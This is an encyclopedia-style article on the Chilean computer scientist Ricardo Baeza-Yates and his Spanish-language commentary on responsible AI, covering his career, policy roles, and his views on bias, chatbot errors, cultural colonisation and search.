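# Ricardo Baeza-Yates's Spanish-language public commentary on AI ethics

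## Baeza-Yates's career and his Spanish-language platforms

Ricardo Baeza-Yates is a Chilean computer scientist, born in Santiago in 1961, who built his reputation in web search and now comments on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He gives interviews to the press in Chile and Spain, writes essays for university magazines and speaks at seminars, all in Spanish. His main subjects are bias, chatbots, hype, inequality and regulation. He prefers to call the field *IA responsable* (responsible AI) rather than "ethical" or "trustworthy" AI. He uses the term to mean that identifiable people and institutions answer for the effects of the AI they build and use.

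Readers need some knowledge of how these systems work to follow his arguments. Machine learning is software that learns its behaviour from examples. To catch spam, a programmer can write rules by hand, or can give a program thousands of messages that people have already sorted and let it adjust its internal numbers until its sorting matches theirs. A language model is a machine-learning system trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. It can produce whole pages by adding each prediction to the passage and predicting again. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on language models that have been further trained to answer people. Generative AI is the broader class of systems that produce text, images, sound or video.

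### From web search to AI ethics

Baeza-Yates earned his first degrees at the Universidad de Chile and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, in 1989. The Universidad de Chile made him a full professor at 34, younger than anyone before him. According to ANID, Chile's national research agency, he has been on the staff of the Universidad de Chile since 1985 and of the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona since 2004; both posts are now part-time. His field is information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents that answer a query, and he co-wrote one of its standard textbooks, *Modern Information Retrieval* (1999, second edition 2011).

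Baeza-Yates was vice president of research at Yahoo Labs from 2006 to 2016. He opened its Barcelona laboratory, later moved to California and led teams of up to 150 people, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC, 2025). He was then chief technology officer of NTENT, a Californian search company, until 2020. From 2021 to 2025 he was director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, on its Silicon Valley campus. In 2024 Chile gave him its National Prize for Applied and Technological Sciences. He told Graells-Garrido in *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*, a 2025 interview for a Universidad de Chile magazine, that he took the prize as a sign that computing is now considered a mature science, "al menos en Chile" (at least in Chile).

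In the same interview he said that he began using AI only in 2006, after leaving Chile. Before that he had used clustering, a way of grouping similar items automatically, to suggest queries in TodoCL, a search engine for the Chilean web. His interest in bias also came from his work on search. People click on the first results partly because those results come first, and a search engine that learns from clicks has to allow for that. He then turned to differences between groups of users, such as what men and women search for.

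This history gives him first-hand authority on search engines, the data users leave behind, and how both go wrong. He has not held a long post at a company that trains the largest language models, so he speaks about chatbots as an expert in a related technology. He is a well-informed outsider on law and economics, and his claims there need support from other people's work.

### The Barcelona appointment and Theodora AI

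On 27 May 2025 BSC announced that Baeza-Yates was joining as director of its new AI Institute. He was to set up and run the institute and coordinate more than 320 AI researchers already working across the centre. In a statement of 25 August, reprinted in AIwire's *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025), BSC announced that it and Baeza-Yates had agreed he would not continue after 31 August, "due to unfulfilled mutual expectations". BSC thanked him for his work but did not say what those expectations were or who had not met them.

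Sources differ on when he became director. According to BSC's August statement, he directed the institute from May, but Graells-Garrido, writing in 2025, expected him to become director "en septiembre próximo" (the coming September). A part-time start over the summer would fit both accounts, and *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, a podcast guest page on CRO.CAFE, describes the job as part-time. That page also lists the directorship as his current title, which is out of date.

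He is now chief scientific officer of Theodora AI, a Chilean startup. Microsoft's *Theodora AI's patented technology on Azure helps companies fight hidden biases* (2025), a customer story from the company's cloud supplier, names the lawyer María José Martabit as founder and Baeza-Yates as a co-founder who joined her. Theodora sells organisations analyses of their communications. Its products include a report that measures bias by gender, age, disability, nationality, religion and several other categories, and a detector that identifies specific problems and recommends changes. The company also offers a tool that monitors what people write about a brand online, and a test of unconscious bias in individuals, adapted from the Implicit Association Test used in psychology.

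Microsoft repeats Theodora's figure of more than 100,000 biases found in over 50 organisations. The number is hard to use without a definition of what counts as one bias. The scientific case for the product relies heavily on Baeza-Yates's own work. The company behind it lists six publications as relevant research, all with him as an author, in *Theodora* (2025), its entry in a catalogue of AI projects kept by IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices.

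He therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. Theodora's market grows as organisations worry more about biased language, and Microsoft describes one of Theodora's tools as a help in complying with regulations. This interest bears most directly on his claims about how common bias is and whether software can measure and correct it. It has little to do with, say, his views on youth unemployment. He also has an interest in search. An undated speaker biography, TU Wien's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, lists him as search chief scientist at You.com, which sells search infrastructure for AI products, and as a part-time professor at KTH in Stockholm. When he argues that retrieving information is safer than having a model predict an answer, he is defending both his life's work and a line of business. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are a good reason to check his claims about bias and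 retrieval against evidence from people without a commercial stake.

### Interviews, essays and talks

"Influence" can mean that journalists quote someone, that institutions give him a seat, or that he changes a law, policy or decision. Each needs separate evidence. Baeza-Yates has been quoted for years and has held several seats. His roles brought him closest to government policy in Chile's AI policy and Spain's AI strategy, but the evidence does not show that he changed either.

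His press interviews show how his public role has shifted. In June 2018 SINC, a Spanish science news agency, interviewed him as an expert on the web. The article's title, *El diseño de algoritmos tiene una carga ética enorme* (Luna, 2018), comes from his remark that designing algorithms carries an enormous ethical load. He also said that many programmers were unaware of it. But ethics was one topic among several, and much of the article is about semantic search, which NTENT was developing, and Barcelona as a place to hire engineers.

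In September 2021 Baeza-Yates spoke at a seminar on algorithmic justice and gender organised by Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres, a public body for women's equality. The Spanish magazine La Marea covered the seminar and quoted half a dozen speakers, including him, most of whom warned against handing social decisions to algorithms. The reporter noted that Baeza-Yates differed on some points. He argued that algorithms are more consistent than people, since a judge may give different sentences for the same facts.

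The Spanish magazine *Ethic* published a long interview with him on 15 June 2022, in which Romans (2022) asked him about the digital divide, democracy and the European Union's draft AI law. He also complained that universities give little credit for public communication when they assess their staff, and said they should value it as highly as research papers or teaching. A Brazilian site published a Portuguese translation of the interview within a week.

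In September 2026, the Chilean daily *El Mercurio* published an article devoted to his reactions to an essay by Bill Gates on the turbulent age of AI. The article appears on the site of GDA, an alliance of Latin American newspapers, under the title *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*. Eight years after the SINC interview, a national newspaper was treating him as the person to ask when a famous technologist comments on AI. The article introduces him as a leading figure in responsible AI and gives his title at Theodora, but does not explain what Theodora sells.

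His own Spanish essays appear mainly in magazines and journals of the Universidad de Chile. The computer science department's contents page for an issue on AI (DCC Universidad de Chile, 2021) lists his "Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética" (A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox). In a later essay, *¿Podemos contener a la inteligencia artificial generativa?*, he asks whether generative AI can be contained or will bring the end of digital truth. *Recomendaciones para una IA responsable*, the most technical of the three, covers the properties of software systems that can have legal or ethical effects and makes recommendations about some of them.

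The university has also interviewed him about the National Prize. In *Mi utopía es que si la IA hace todos los trabajos*, Martínez and Gutiérrez asked him to compare computing in Chile with that in Europe and the United States. Graells-Garrido, who conducted the other interview, wrote his doctoral thesis under Baeza-Yates's supervision. These friendly venues at his own institution present his views at length but provide little evidence of demand for them elsewhere.

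There is no evidence that he writes a regular column for any of these outlets. He writes occasional essays, and journalists ask him for comment.

### OptIA

A biography at UFMG, a Brazilian federal university, lists Baeza-Yates as an expert in the Global Partnership on AI, on a policy committee of the computing society ACM, and in fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative for Latin America and the Caribbean. This shows that he had access to these bodies, but not what he did there.

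A group of professionals from different disciplines, who began meeting online during the pandemic, founded OptIA, the Observatorio Público para la Transparencia e Inclusión Algorítmica (Public Observatory for Algorithmic Transparency and Inclusion), as a Chilean non-governmental organisation. In *OptIA*, a 2021 article, Baeza-Yates, Barros and the seven other directors justified its founding by arguing that Chile had no adequate rules on data protection, cybersecurity or computer crime, and that the national AI policy then under discussion provided neither a governing structure nor money. The other directors included Catherine Muñoz and Danielle Zaror. Baeza-Yates describes himself as OptIA's co-founder and director of research.

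OptIA was mainly concerned with the state's use of AI. Its directors wanted public bodies to stop buying or using systems whose trade secrets or confidentiality agreements prevent public review. They asked for public registers of algorithms, so that citizens would not have to request the information, and for independent experts to assess each system's risks and benefits. They also wanted public-private partnerships to publish their supplier contracts and conflicts of interest, and people affected by a system to be able to assess it themselves and oppose its use. The directors added a set of principles, including proportionality, non-discrimination, human oversight and the right to an explanation. Most of this was familiar from international statements on AI ethics. The purchasing rules are more distinctive because an official could apply them to a particular contract.

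One of OptIA's first acts was to respond in writing to the public consultation on Chile's AI policy. In the response, which it posted in January 2021, OptIA asked the government, among other things, to change its definition of AI. The directors thought a purely technical definition could hide a system's social effects and encourage people to trust its output too readily. OptIA also helped organise an international AI meeting that month, in which Baeza-Yates and Muñoz took part.

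This is participation in a policy process, with specific proposals on a specific text. It would count as influence on the policy only if the final version contained a passage that OptIA had proposed and the draft lacked. The directors' article does not identify such a passage. Since nine people signed the article, even a successful proposal could not be credited to Baeza-Yates alone.

### Spain's AI advisory council

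In Spain he sat on a government advisory body, the Consejo Asesor de Inteligencia Artificial (AI Advisory Council). Nadia Calviño, then minister for economic affairs and digital transformation, created it on 8 July 2020 through *Orden ETD/670/2020, de 8 de julio* (2020), published in the official gazette, the BOE. The minister chaired the council and appointed its members for renewable two-year terms. Members were unpaid and could not have a contract with the ministry when they were appointed. The full council had to meet at least twice a year. It could advise on AI policy and comment on the national AI strategy, but its reports were not binding.

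The council began with 18 experts, according to CIT UPC's *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020). La Marea identified Baeza-Yates as a member in September 2021. The council is separate from the International AI Advisory Council, which the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced in *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024).

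BSC made the strongest claim for his influence on a government text when its appointment notice called him a member of the council "that drafted the current AI strategy". This is hard to accept for the original strategy, because Calviño's order creating the council described that document as already "en fase muy avanzada de elaboración" (at a very advanced stage of drafting). CIT UPC made the more modest claim that the experts would help to finalise the strategy and put it into practice. The order did give the council a say in later versions, and BSC may have meant one of those. Even so, a seat on an advisory body of this size does not show which sentences of a strategy, if any, came from him.

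## Bias in data, algorithms, language and culture

Baeza-Yates uses the word bias (*sesgo*) much as statisticians do, to mean a systematic deviation from a reference. A sample with too many young people is biased relative to the population, whether or not this harms anyone. *Bias on the Web* (Baeza-Yates, 2018), the English article on which his Spanish texts rely, added two kinds of bias that come from people: cultural bias, which follows from shared beliefs, and cognitive bias, which affects how people decide.

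Some biases are useful. About 2,000 people, 0.04% of registered editors, wrote the first version of half the entries in the English Wikipedia. Baeza-Yates considers this a positive bias because their early work probably drew in many others. Finding a bias therefore doesn't establish an injustice. Someone first has to choose the reference to measure it against. In *Recomendaciones para una IA responsable*, he says this choice is often up to society, and developers should check it with experts in the field concerned.

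### Where bias enters a system

The most familiar source of bias is data. Baeza-Yates and his colleague Saez-Trumper measured what share of a website's active users produce half its content. They found 7% in a set of almost 40,000 Facebook users, 4% among Amazon reviewers and 2% among 12 million Twitter users. A program that infers public opinion from such sites therefore relies mostly on the posts of a small, prolific minority.

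The goal someone sets for an algorithm can also introduce bias, even when the data are accurate. Baeza-Yates's example is Deliveroo, the food-delivery company. He says its app, set to maximise profit, gave less work to riders who could not or would not work at dinner time, when most orders come in. It made no allowance for valid reasons, such as looking after children.

The example comes from a case that Italian trade unions brought before a court in Bologna. Fernández Sánchez (2021) explains in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo* that Deliveroo ranked riders on two scores. "Participation" counted how often a rider was available between Friday evening and Sunday night. "Reliability" fell when a rider did not work a booked session and, according to VICE's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm*, also when a rider cancelled less than 24 hours ahead. Each Monday the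 best-ranked riders could book the next week's sessions from 11:00, the next group from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00, when fewer sessions remained.

Baeza-Yates's summary fits the participation score. The ruling of 31 December 2020, however, was based on cancellations, because the system treated a rider who was on strike like one who had not bothered to come. The judge, Chiara Zompì, noted that Deliveroo did make exceptions for accidents at work and for faults in its own software. It could have made others, so she called the omission a conscious choice by the company and awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo told VICE that it no longer used the booking system. The company never explained exactly how it calculated the scores, so Baeza-Yates is inferring that the goal was profit. His main point still holds, because the ranking would penalise strikers even if every recorded cancellation were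 genuine. But the judge blamed the company's decision, which "algorithmic bias" describes rather vaguely.

The interface also adds biases. People can click only on what a site shows them, and the advantage of the first position can outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose, as an invented example, that the top position attracts three times as many clicks as the second when the results are equally good. If the first result gets 300 clicks and the second gets 150, dividing the first count by three gives 100 against 150, so the second result is better. A search engine that doesn't make this correction will keep the worse result on top.

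A feedback loop starts when a system's choices shape what users do and their behaviour becomes the data from which the system learns. In his 2018 article, Baeza-Yates gives the example of a photo site that suggests tags. Users accept the suggestions and write fewer tags of their own, so the site gradually loses the human input it needs. One remedy is to show some users new items at random and see what they choose, though the site may lose money while it experiments.

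Second-order bias arises when the output of one system feeds another. For example, a blogger searches for a topic, quotes a few of the top results and publishes a new page, which search engines then index. A ranking error can spread in this way to pages whose authors did not know a ranking had influenced them. Baeza-Yates and two colleagues found in 2008 that about 35% of the content on the Chilean web was duplicated.

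### Coverage and averages

*Recomendaciones* offers a simple check for biased data, which is to group the people in the training data, for instance by age, and compare each group's share with its share in the census of the country where the system will run. The following figures, for a dataset of 10,000 records, are invented.

| Age group | Training records | Share of records | Share of census | Records at census share |
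| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children and adolescents | 1,500 | 15% | 25% | 2,500 |
| Adults up to 65 | 8,000 | 80% | 60% | 6,000 |
| Over 65 | 500 | 5% | 15% | 1,500 |

The dataset has a third of the older people it should have. The developers would need to add 1,833 children and 1,500 people over 65 to match the census without removing any adults.

A model's average accuracy can hide how poorly it works for an underrepresented group. Suppose the developers test the finished model on 10,000 people with the same skewed age mix. It is right for 97% of the 9,500 people aged 65 or under, which makes 9,215 correct answers, and for 70% of the 500 people over 65, which makes 350. Its overall accuracy is therefore 95.65%, but the older group accounts for 150 of the 435 errors despite being only 5% of the people tested. With an age mix that matched the census, the same model would score 92.95%.

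Baeza-Yates adds that a group's share of the data should reflect how difficult its cases are, as well as how many there are. If older patients are harder to diagnose because they have several illnesses at once, a share of records that matches the census may still be too small. He suggests asking experts when there is no direct measure of difficulty. The absolute number of records also matters, because a dataset of 100 people can match the census and still contain only 15 people over 65. Comparing a dataset with the census can reveal a gap, but developers have to report errors for each group to show whether a model works equally well for everyone.

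### The AI surgeon

His essay "Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética", published in Revista Bits de Ciencia's *Inteligencia artificial* (2021), applies the same reasoning to a question from Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning. In February 2020, Hinton asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose either an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

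The misleading dichotomy in the title is the choice between the two surgeons. Baeza-Yates says he would prefer a human surgeon with AI support, and that a rational patient would not decide based on an average without knowing how it was calculated. Here is an invented case that fits Hinton's figures. The AI surgeon cures 95% of typical patients, who make up four fifths of the total, and 70% of unusual ones, for an average of 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, an unusual patient is better off with the human.

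Baeza-Yates assumes that the machine's error grows with the complexity of the case and shrinks with the number of training examples of that complexity. A case twice as hard, with a quarter as many examples, would then have eight times the error. Human surgeons' performance varies with mood and sleep, but he thinks they can apply their experience to surprises. He therefore recommends the machine for a typical patient with a standard cancer and the human for everyone else. The essay's graphs illustrate these assumptions, not measurements, and he admits that he is assuming a lot. His assumption about people is the weakest, since human surgeons also see few rare cases.

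Baeza-Yates thinks AI surgeons should probably be legally allowed, under strict rules on training data, tests for biased results and some level of explanation. He also wants warnings about patients the machine is unsuitable for, such as those taking medicines.

The ethical paradox is that AI surgeons need to learn from excellent human surgeons, who become excellent by practising first on standard cases, where the machine would be the safer choice. Improving the machines for everyone therefore requires some patients to accept a higher risk now. He writes that choosing those patients at random would be fairest, but hard in a capitalist world full of biases. He does not return to his own third option, which might ease the problem by letting a trainee operate on standard cases with the machine's help.

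### Bias against noise

When Baeza-Yates defended algorithms at the 2021 seminar on algorithmic justice, he called the inconsistency of human judges "noise", a term he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and said it is sometimes worse than bias.

An invented example shows when noise is worse than bias. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months. Three judges give 18, 24 and 30 months, so they are noisy but have no bias on average. An algorithm always gives 27. Statisticians often measure total error by averaging the squared errors, which gives 24 for the judges and 9 for the algorithm. The algorithm has the lower error, although every defendant serves three months too many. If it always gave 29 months, its error would be 25, slightly higher than the judges'. Whether noise is worse depends on the size of each, and this measure doesn't account for who bears the error, which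 could fall entirely on a single ethnic group.

In support, he cited a study that he told La Marea had found the algorithm more biased than judges but fairer because it had no noise. He said it could cut crime by 25% or send fewer people to prison. He probably meant *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of US judges' decisions about whether defendants should await trial at home or in jail. The researchers could observe new crimes only among defendants whom judges had released, so they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the effects of a different policy. In their simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.8% with no change in jailing, or the jail population by 42% with no rise in crime.

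If this is the study, Baeza-Yates gets an important point wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues found that these gains were possible while reducing the percentage of African Americans and Hispanics in jail, which supports his argument better than his own version does. They did find that judges react to "noise", but they meant that judges treat irrelevant details of a case as informative. His premise that judges are inconsistent has other support. Mullainathan, a co-author of the study, reports in later work that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day.

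Still, not every algorithm is better than a person. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that it was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

Two other speakers at the seminar raised objections that would apply even if the algorithm made fewer mistakes. Margarita Padilla, a computer engineer, said that people can challenge a decision only if it comes with reasons. A judge who mentions a rape victim's miniskirt has at least stated a prejudice that others can attack. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, founder of the Ethical Tech Society, argued that predicting reoffending means judging a person by the history of people with similar profiles, which organises the future around the past. Baeza-Yates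 has a partial answer to Padilla, since an auditor can measure an algorithm's bias by running it on thousands of cases, which nobody can do with a judge. But the audit helps a defendant only if someone outside the company is allowed to carry it out and a court will consider the result.

### The paradox of categories

Auditing whether an algorithm treats one ethnic group more harshly requires records of who belongs to that group, which makes Baeza-Yates uneasy. He writes in *Recomendaciones* that much of the problem of bias comes from social categories with no scientific justification. He names race and sexual preference, though his source for the second is a Twitter thread about biological sex. In both cases, he says, people have reduced a complex, multidimensional space to a few arbitrary categories. Intersectional analysis, which looks at combinations such as poor Indigenous women, recovers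 some of the lost detail but in a sense also confirms the categories.

Baeza-Yates says the solution is, "por supuesto" (of course), to get rid of such categories. He also points out the paradox that without them nobody can measure the harm biased data have already done.

The paradox is real, but his solution does not follow from the biology. A racial category can be biologically arbitrary and still determine who gets a job. Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, point out that racial discrimination in Latin America affects access to education, employment and political participation. An employer can turn away Black applicants whether or not race has a genetic basis, and deleting the race column from a database does not change what he sees at the interview. The useful categories for measuring discrimination are the ones people apply when they discriminate. Baeza-Yates has a stronger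 point when he worries that official racial categories can harden divisions, which is a reason to limit who holds such data and what they may use it for.

### Classism, Chilean Spanish and "cultural colonisation"

When Graells-Garrido asked which biases to watch for in AI for Spanish speakers, Baeza-Yates named classism and *chilenismos*, Chilean expressions that people elsewhere may not understand. He added that most biases apply to any language and region. This is true of mechanisms such as people's tendency to click on the first result, but less true of the prejudices themselves or the methods for removing them.

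Robles and colleagues tested language models for bias with 4,156 Spanish prompts built on popular Latin American sayings about class, race, gender and national origin. Each prompt describes two people and asks a question about them, for example which of two football players, one Black and one white, is lazy. In one half of the test, the prompts give too little information, so the only correct answer is that nobody can tell. In the other half, they include the missing facts. The score combines the share of wrong answers with the direction of the mistakes, so a model that errs 10% of the time scores worse if all its errors fall on the disadvantaged group than if they fall evenly on both. The researchers found that techniques for reducing bias in English did not transfer well to Spanish. They also explain that translating an English test is not enough because stereotypes vary by place. Those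 about Latin American migrants in the United States often concern illegal entry or poor English, while Colombians and Peruvians may accuse Venezuelans of taking jobs.

He also criticises generative AI more broadly for *colonización cultural* (cultural colonisation). He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that it relies mainly on material from the United States and other developed countries, so its answers come from those cultures. His favourite example is the number of continents. He says a chatbot will answer seven because people in the United States count North and South America separately, whereas many Latin Americans learn at school that America is one continent. He fears that on more complicated subjects, people could absorb another culture and lose their own. Neither way of counting continents is false, so the chatbot's answer is not a hallucination. The answer may also change with the language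 of the question.

The best test of the idea so far supports part of it. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia articles to write more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries, and a comparable set about Spain. One question is about which social group Chileans insult with the word *flaite*. The answer is lower-class people whom the speaker considers badly behaved, so the question tests both classism and Chilean usage. All nine models with results did better on the questions about Spain. These are some of their scores on the Spanish-language questions.

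| Model | Spanish-speaking Latin America | Spain | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8% | 79.1% | 10.3 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.6% | 81.0% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5% | 88.0% | 6.5 |
| Mistral-small | 78.5% | 84.3% | 5.8 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0% | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Mistral-large | 85.4% | 87.6% | 2.2 |

Models do worse on questions about Latin America than on questions about Spain, even when the language is the same. But the study has no questions about the United States, so it cannot confirm the direction of influence that Baeza-Yates describes. The questions about Spain may also have been easier. More importantly, a multiple-choice test measures what a model can answer when someone asks about Latin America, while the continents example is about which convention it uses when nobody specifies one. A model could answer every test question correctly and still give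 seven as the number of continents.

The gap also varies between models. Among the Mistral models it falls from 5.8 points in the small version to 2.2 in the large one, but Kimi-K2-thinking, another large model, has one of the widest gaps. The tests that developers use lean towards Spain as well. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of language models for Spanish and the other languages of Spain and Latin America, estimates that less than 25% of its Spanish datasets came from Latin America. It had no datasets in the region's Indigenous languages.

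When asked what the South could do to defend its identity, Baeza-Yates recommended faster regulation and praised Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which would do little to change the culture in a model's training data. Chile tried a more direct remedy in February 2026, when it led the launch of Latam-GPT, which Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes as the first open-source language model trained on Latin American data. Gabriel Boric, then president, called it "strategic and urgent" for the region to help develop AI.

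According to Karmim and colleagues, Latam-GPT's developers took Llama 3.1 70B, a model from the US company Meta, and trained it further on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Spanish, Portuguese and English, many of them from Latin American sources. Latam-GPT therefore started with whatever Llama had learned from its mostly non-Latin American data. Results for PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, suggest that regional training does not guarantee an advantage. PatagonIA scored about the same as GPT-4.1-mini on a test about Latin America and below the general-purpose Mistral-medium, which scored 83.9%, though the test covered the whole region and not just Chile. In March 2026, Karmim and colleagues left Latam-GPT's row in the results table blank, pending results from its official release.

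## Chatbot errors, AI hype and the harms he puts first

In February 2023 a Brazilian LinkedIn user posted ChatGPT's list of leading Brazilian AI researchers who had died in the previous two decades. The list included Baeza-Yates, who isn't Brazilian, with false claims that he had worked at the University of São Paulo for many years and had died in 2021. He opened his 2023 essay on generative AI with this story. By then ChatGPT had a newer model, GPT-4, which no longer listed him as dead but produced a biography with seven false statements and two grammatical mistakes. He printed the biography as a puzzle for readers and said such errors are hard to find because he is the only complete expert on his own life.

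His other main example is a question about which European capital is the highest. In December 2022 ChatGPT answered it differently in Spanish and in English. The English answer began with a bluff, then named the right capital, but wrongly added that Bern came second. By April 2023 the answer had changed to Madrid, which was wrong. He calls this *chamullar*, Chilean slang for bluffing or talking one's way through. The examples describe chatbots from that winter and spring and don't show how often chatbots err in 2026.

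Baeza-Yates concluded that using ChatGPT as a search engine was a bad idea, because a serious search engine gives the same answer in every language. He feared a new Tower of Babel in which people with incompatible beliefs all cite the same chatbot as the truth. Giving the same answer in every language works for the elevation of a capital city but works badly for the number of continents, his own example of cultural colonisation, because a Chilean and a US user may reasonably want different answers.

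To explain the mismatch, he guessed that ChatGPT had at first learned each language separately, and that by April 2023 it was translating questions into English and the answers back. But developers normally train one model on text in many languages together. Such a model can still give different answers in different languages, because a fact may be common in its English training text and rare in the Spanish.

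### From next-word prediction to understanding

Baeza-Yates argues in the essay that ChatGPT doesn't really understand what it writes, because it predicts the most likely next word. He adds that it has no database of knowledge behind it, so it can't know whether a statement is false and therefore isn't really lying.

But a training goal doesn't determine what a system must learn to meet it. To predict the last line of a proof, a program could copy the endings of similar proofs, or it could work out what follows from the lines above. Both methods predict the next word, but only the first looks like bluffing. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers, which reward something other than the most likely word. A chatbot that searches the web does have a store of documents to draw on.

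Baeza-Yates also said that a system of this kind "a veces acierta y otras no" (is sometimes right and sometimes not). This was a fair description in 2023, but models have since become far more capable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention two results from 2026. One is AI-assisted, computer-verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The other is a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for prime numbers. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

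They themselves study how reliably models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Rare errors add up, so a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries gets all four right only 88.5% of the time.

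The 86% figure is relevant to his complaint that ChatGPT's answer depended on how people phrased the question, a problem that has shrunk but not gone away. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that had already led a model to make mistakes, so models are probably more consistent in everyday use than their figure suggests. But their test mostly covers reasoning, counting and interpreting pictures, so it is weak evidence of how often a model invents facts for a biography.

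Baeza-Yates doesn't define "understanding", and whether any of this refutes his claim depends on what he means by it. If understanding means using ideas correctly on a problem nobody has solved, a new proof is good evidence that a model has some. If it means a conscious grasp of meaning, a proof can't show that, because Lean accepts any correct proof, whatever produced it. Errors don't settle the question either. He compares ChatGPT to students who get something wrong because they write more than the exam asks for, but those students usually understand part of the subject.

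In 2025 he told Graells-Garrido that people have a "sesgo humanizador", a bias towards describing AI in human terms. He said that language models do not read or write, because they understand nothing. In his account, they process and generate data, but don't think, much less feel. He admitted that human terms are hard to avoid, and his own essay refers to ChatGPT's "arrogance" and "innocence". Even *chamullar* suggests a speaker who knows that he doesn't know. The warning is still useful, since someone who believes that a chatbot "knows" things may check it less. But it assumes that models understand nothing, so it can't also be evidence for that claim.

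### The search engine that is almost always right

In the same interview, he also worried about errors in search. Many search products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Baeza-Yates thinks this works well in narrow settings but can go wrong in open ones, and he wants particular care in health. He said that predicting answers is not the same as retrieving information. He borrowed the linguist Emily Bender's argument that a search engine wrong 1% of the time is worse than one wrong half the time, because people will trust the first completely and never notice its errors.

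As stated, the argument fails on the arithmetic. Over 1,000 questions, the first engine gives 10 wrong answers, so a user who believes everything ends up with 10 false beliefs. The second gives 500, so its users end up with fewer than 10 false beliefs only if they catch more than 490 errors, or over 98%. They also have to check the 500 correct answers, since they can't tell in advance which those are. Emily Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, used milder figures, calling a system that is right 95% of the time "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right 50% of the time. With her figures, users of the worse system would have to catch over 90% of its errors.

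People don't come close to that in experiments. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 122 questions on which the AI model had low confidence, and it got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but did not significantly raise it on those it got wrong. When people were shown the model's answers directly, they adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. If users caught even half the errors of an engine that is wrong half the time, they would still come away from 1,000 questions with 250 false beliefs.

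Users might become warier after seeing an engine fail repeatedly, but perhaps not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so five times as many errors lowered the bid by less than a quarter. People didn't fully trust even the best tool, but they still saw some value in the worst one. The study tested diagrams, however, and a bad diagram is easier to spot than a false fact.

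Bender's comparison could hold with an extra premise, such as that unnoticed errors do more damage. If users of the worse engine somehow caught 90% of its errors, 50 would remain, and each of the better engine's 10 errors would have to do more than five times as much harm as each of those 50. This is possible, since people may look up a drug dose on an engine they trust and use the other one only for trivia. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a paper on AI in education, describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. When the aid failed to flag a problem, they missed it 55% of the time. That supports the worry about near-perfect systems, though the experiments compared the aid with no aid, not with one that is wrong half the time.

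Bender has a better argument, which doesn't depend on error rates. Someone who types a medical question into an ordinary search engine may see links to a university hospital, a commercial health site, a television doctor and a patients' forum. Comparing them teaches the user which sources to trust, and a single answer removes that opportunity even when it is correct. Some experimental evidence supports showing people the sources. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of how people check AI answers against documents, found that retrieved passages made participants rely less on the AI. With explanations written by a language model, participants relied on the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors. This is a good reason to prefer retrieval, and Baeza-Yates can argue for it without the 1% engine.

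### Between company marketing and "dystopian" scientists

Baeza-Yates places himself between what he calls "el márketing exagerado de las grandes tecnológicas" (the exaggerated marketing of big tech companies) and the dystopian predictions of some AI scientists. Commenting on Bill Gates's essay in September 2026, he said that such texts help to balance the two, according to GDA.

Baeza-Yates is fairly relaxed about the marketing of AI. When Graells-Garrido asked whether AI was a bubble or a lasting change, he answered that it was both, like the internet before 2000, and that nobody knows yet which part is which. This is sensible but hard to disprove, since it would fit both a crash and a boom. A fall in share prices wouldn't show which part will last either, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

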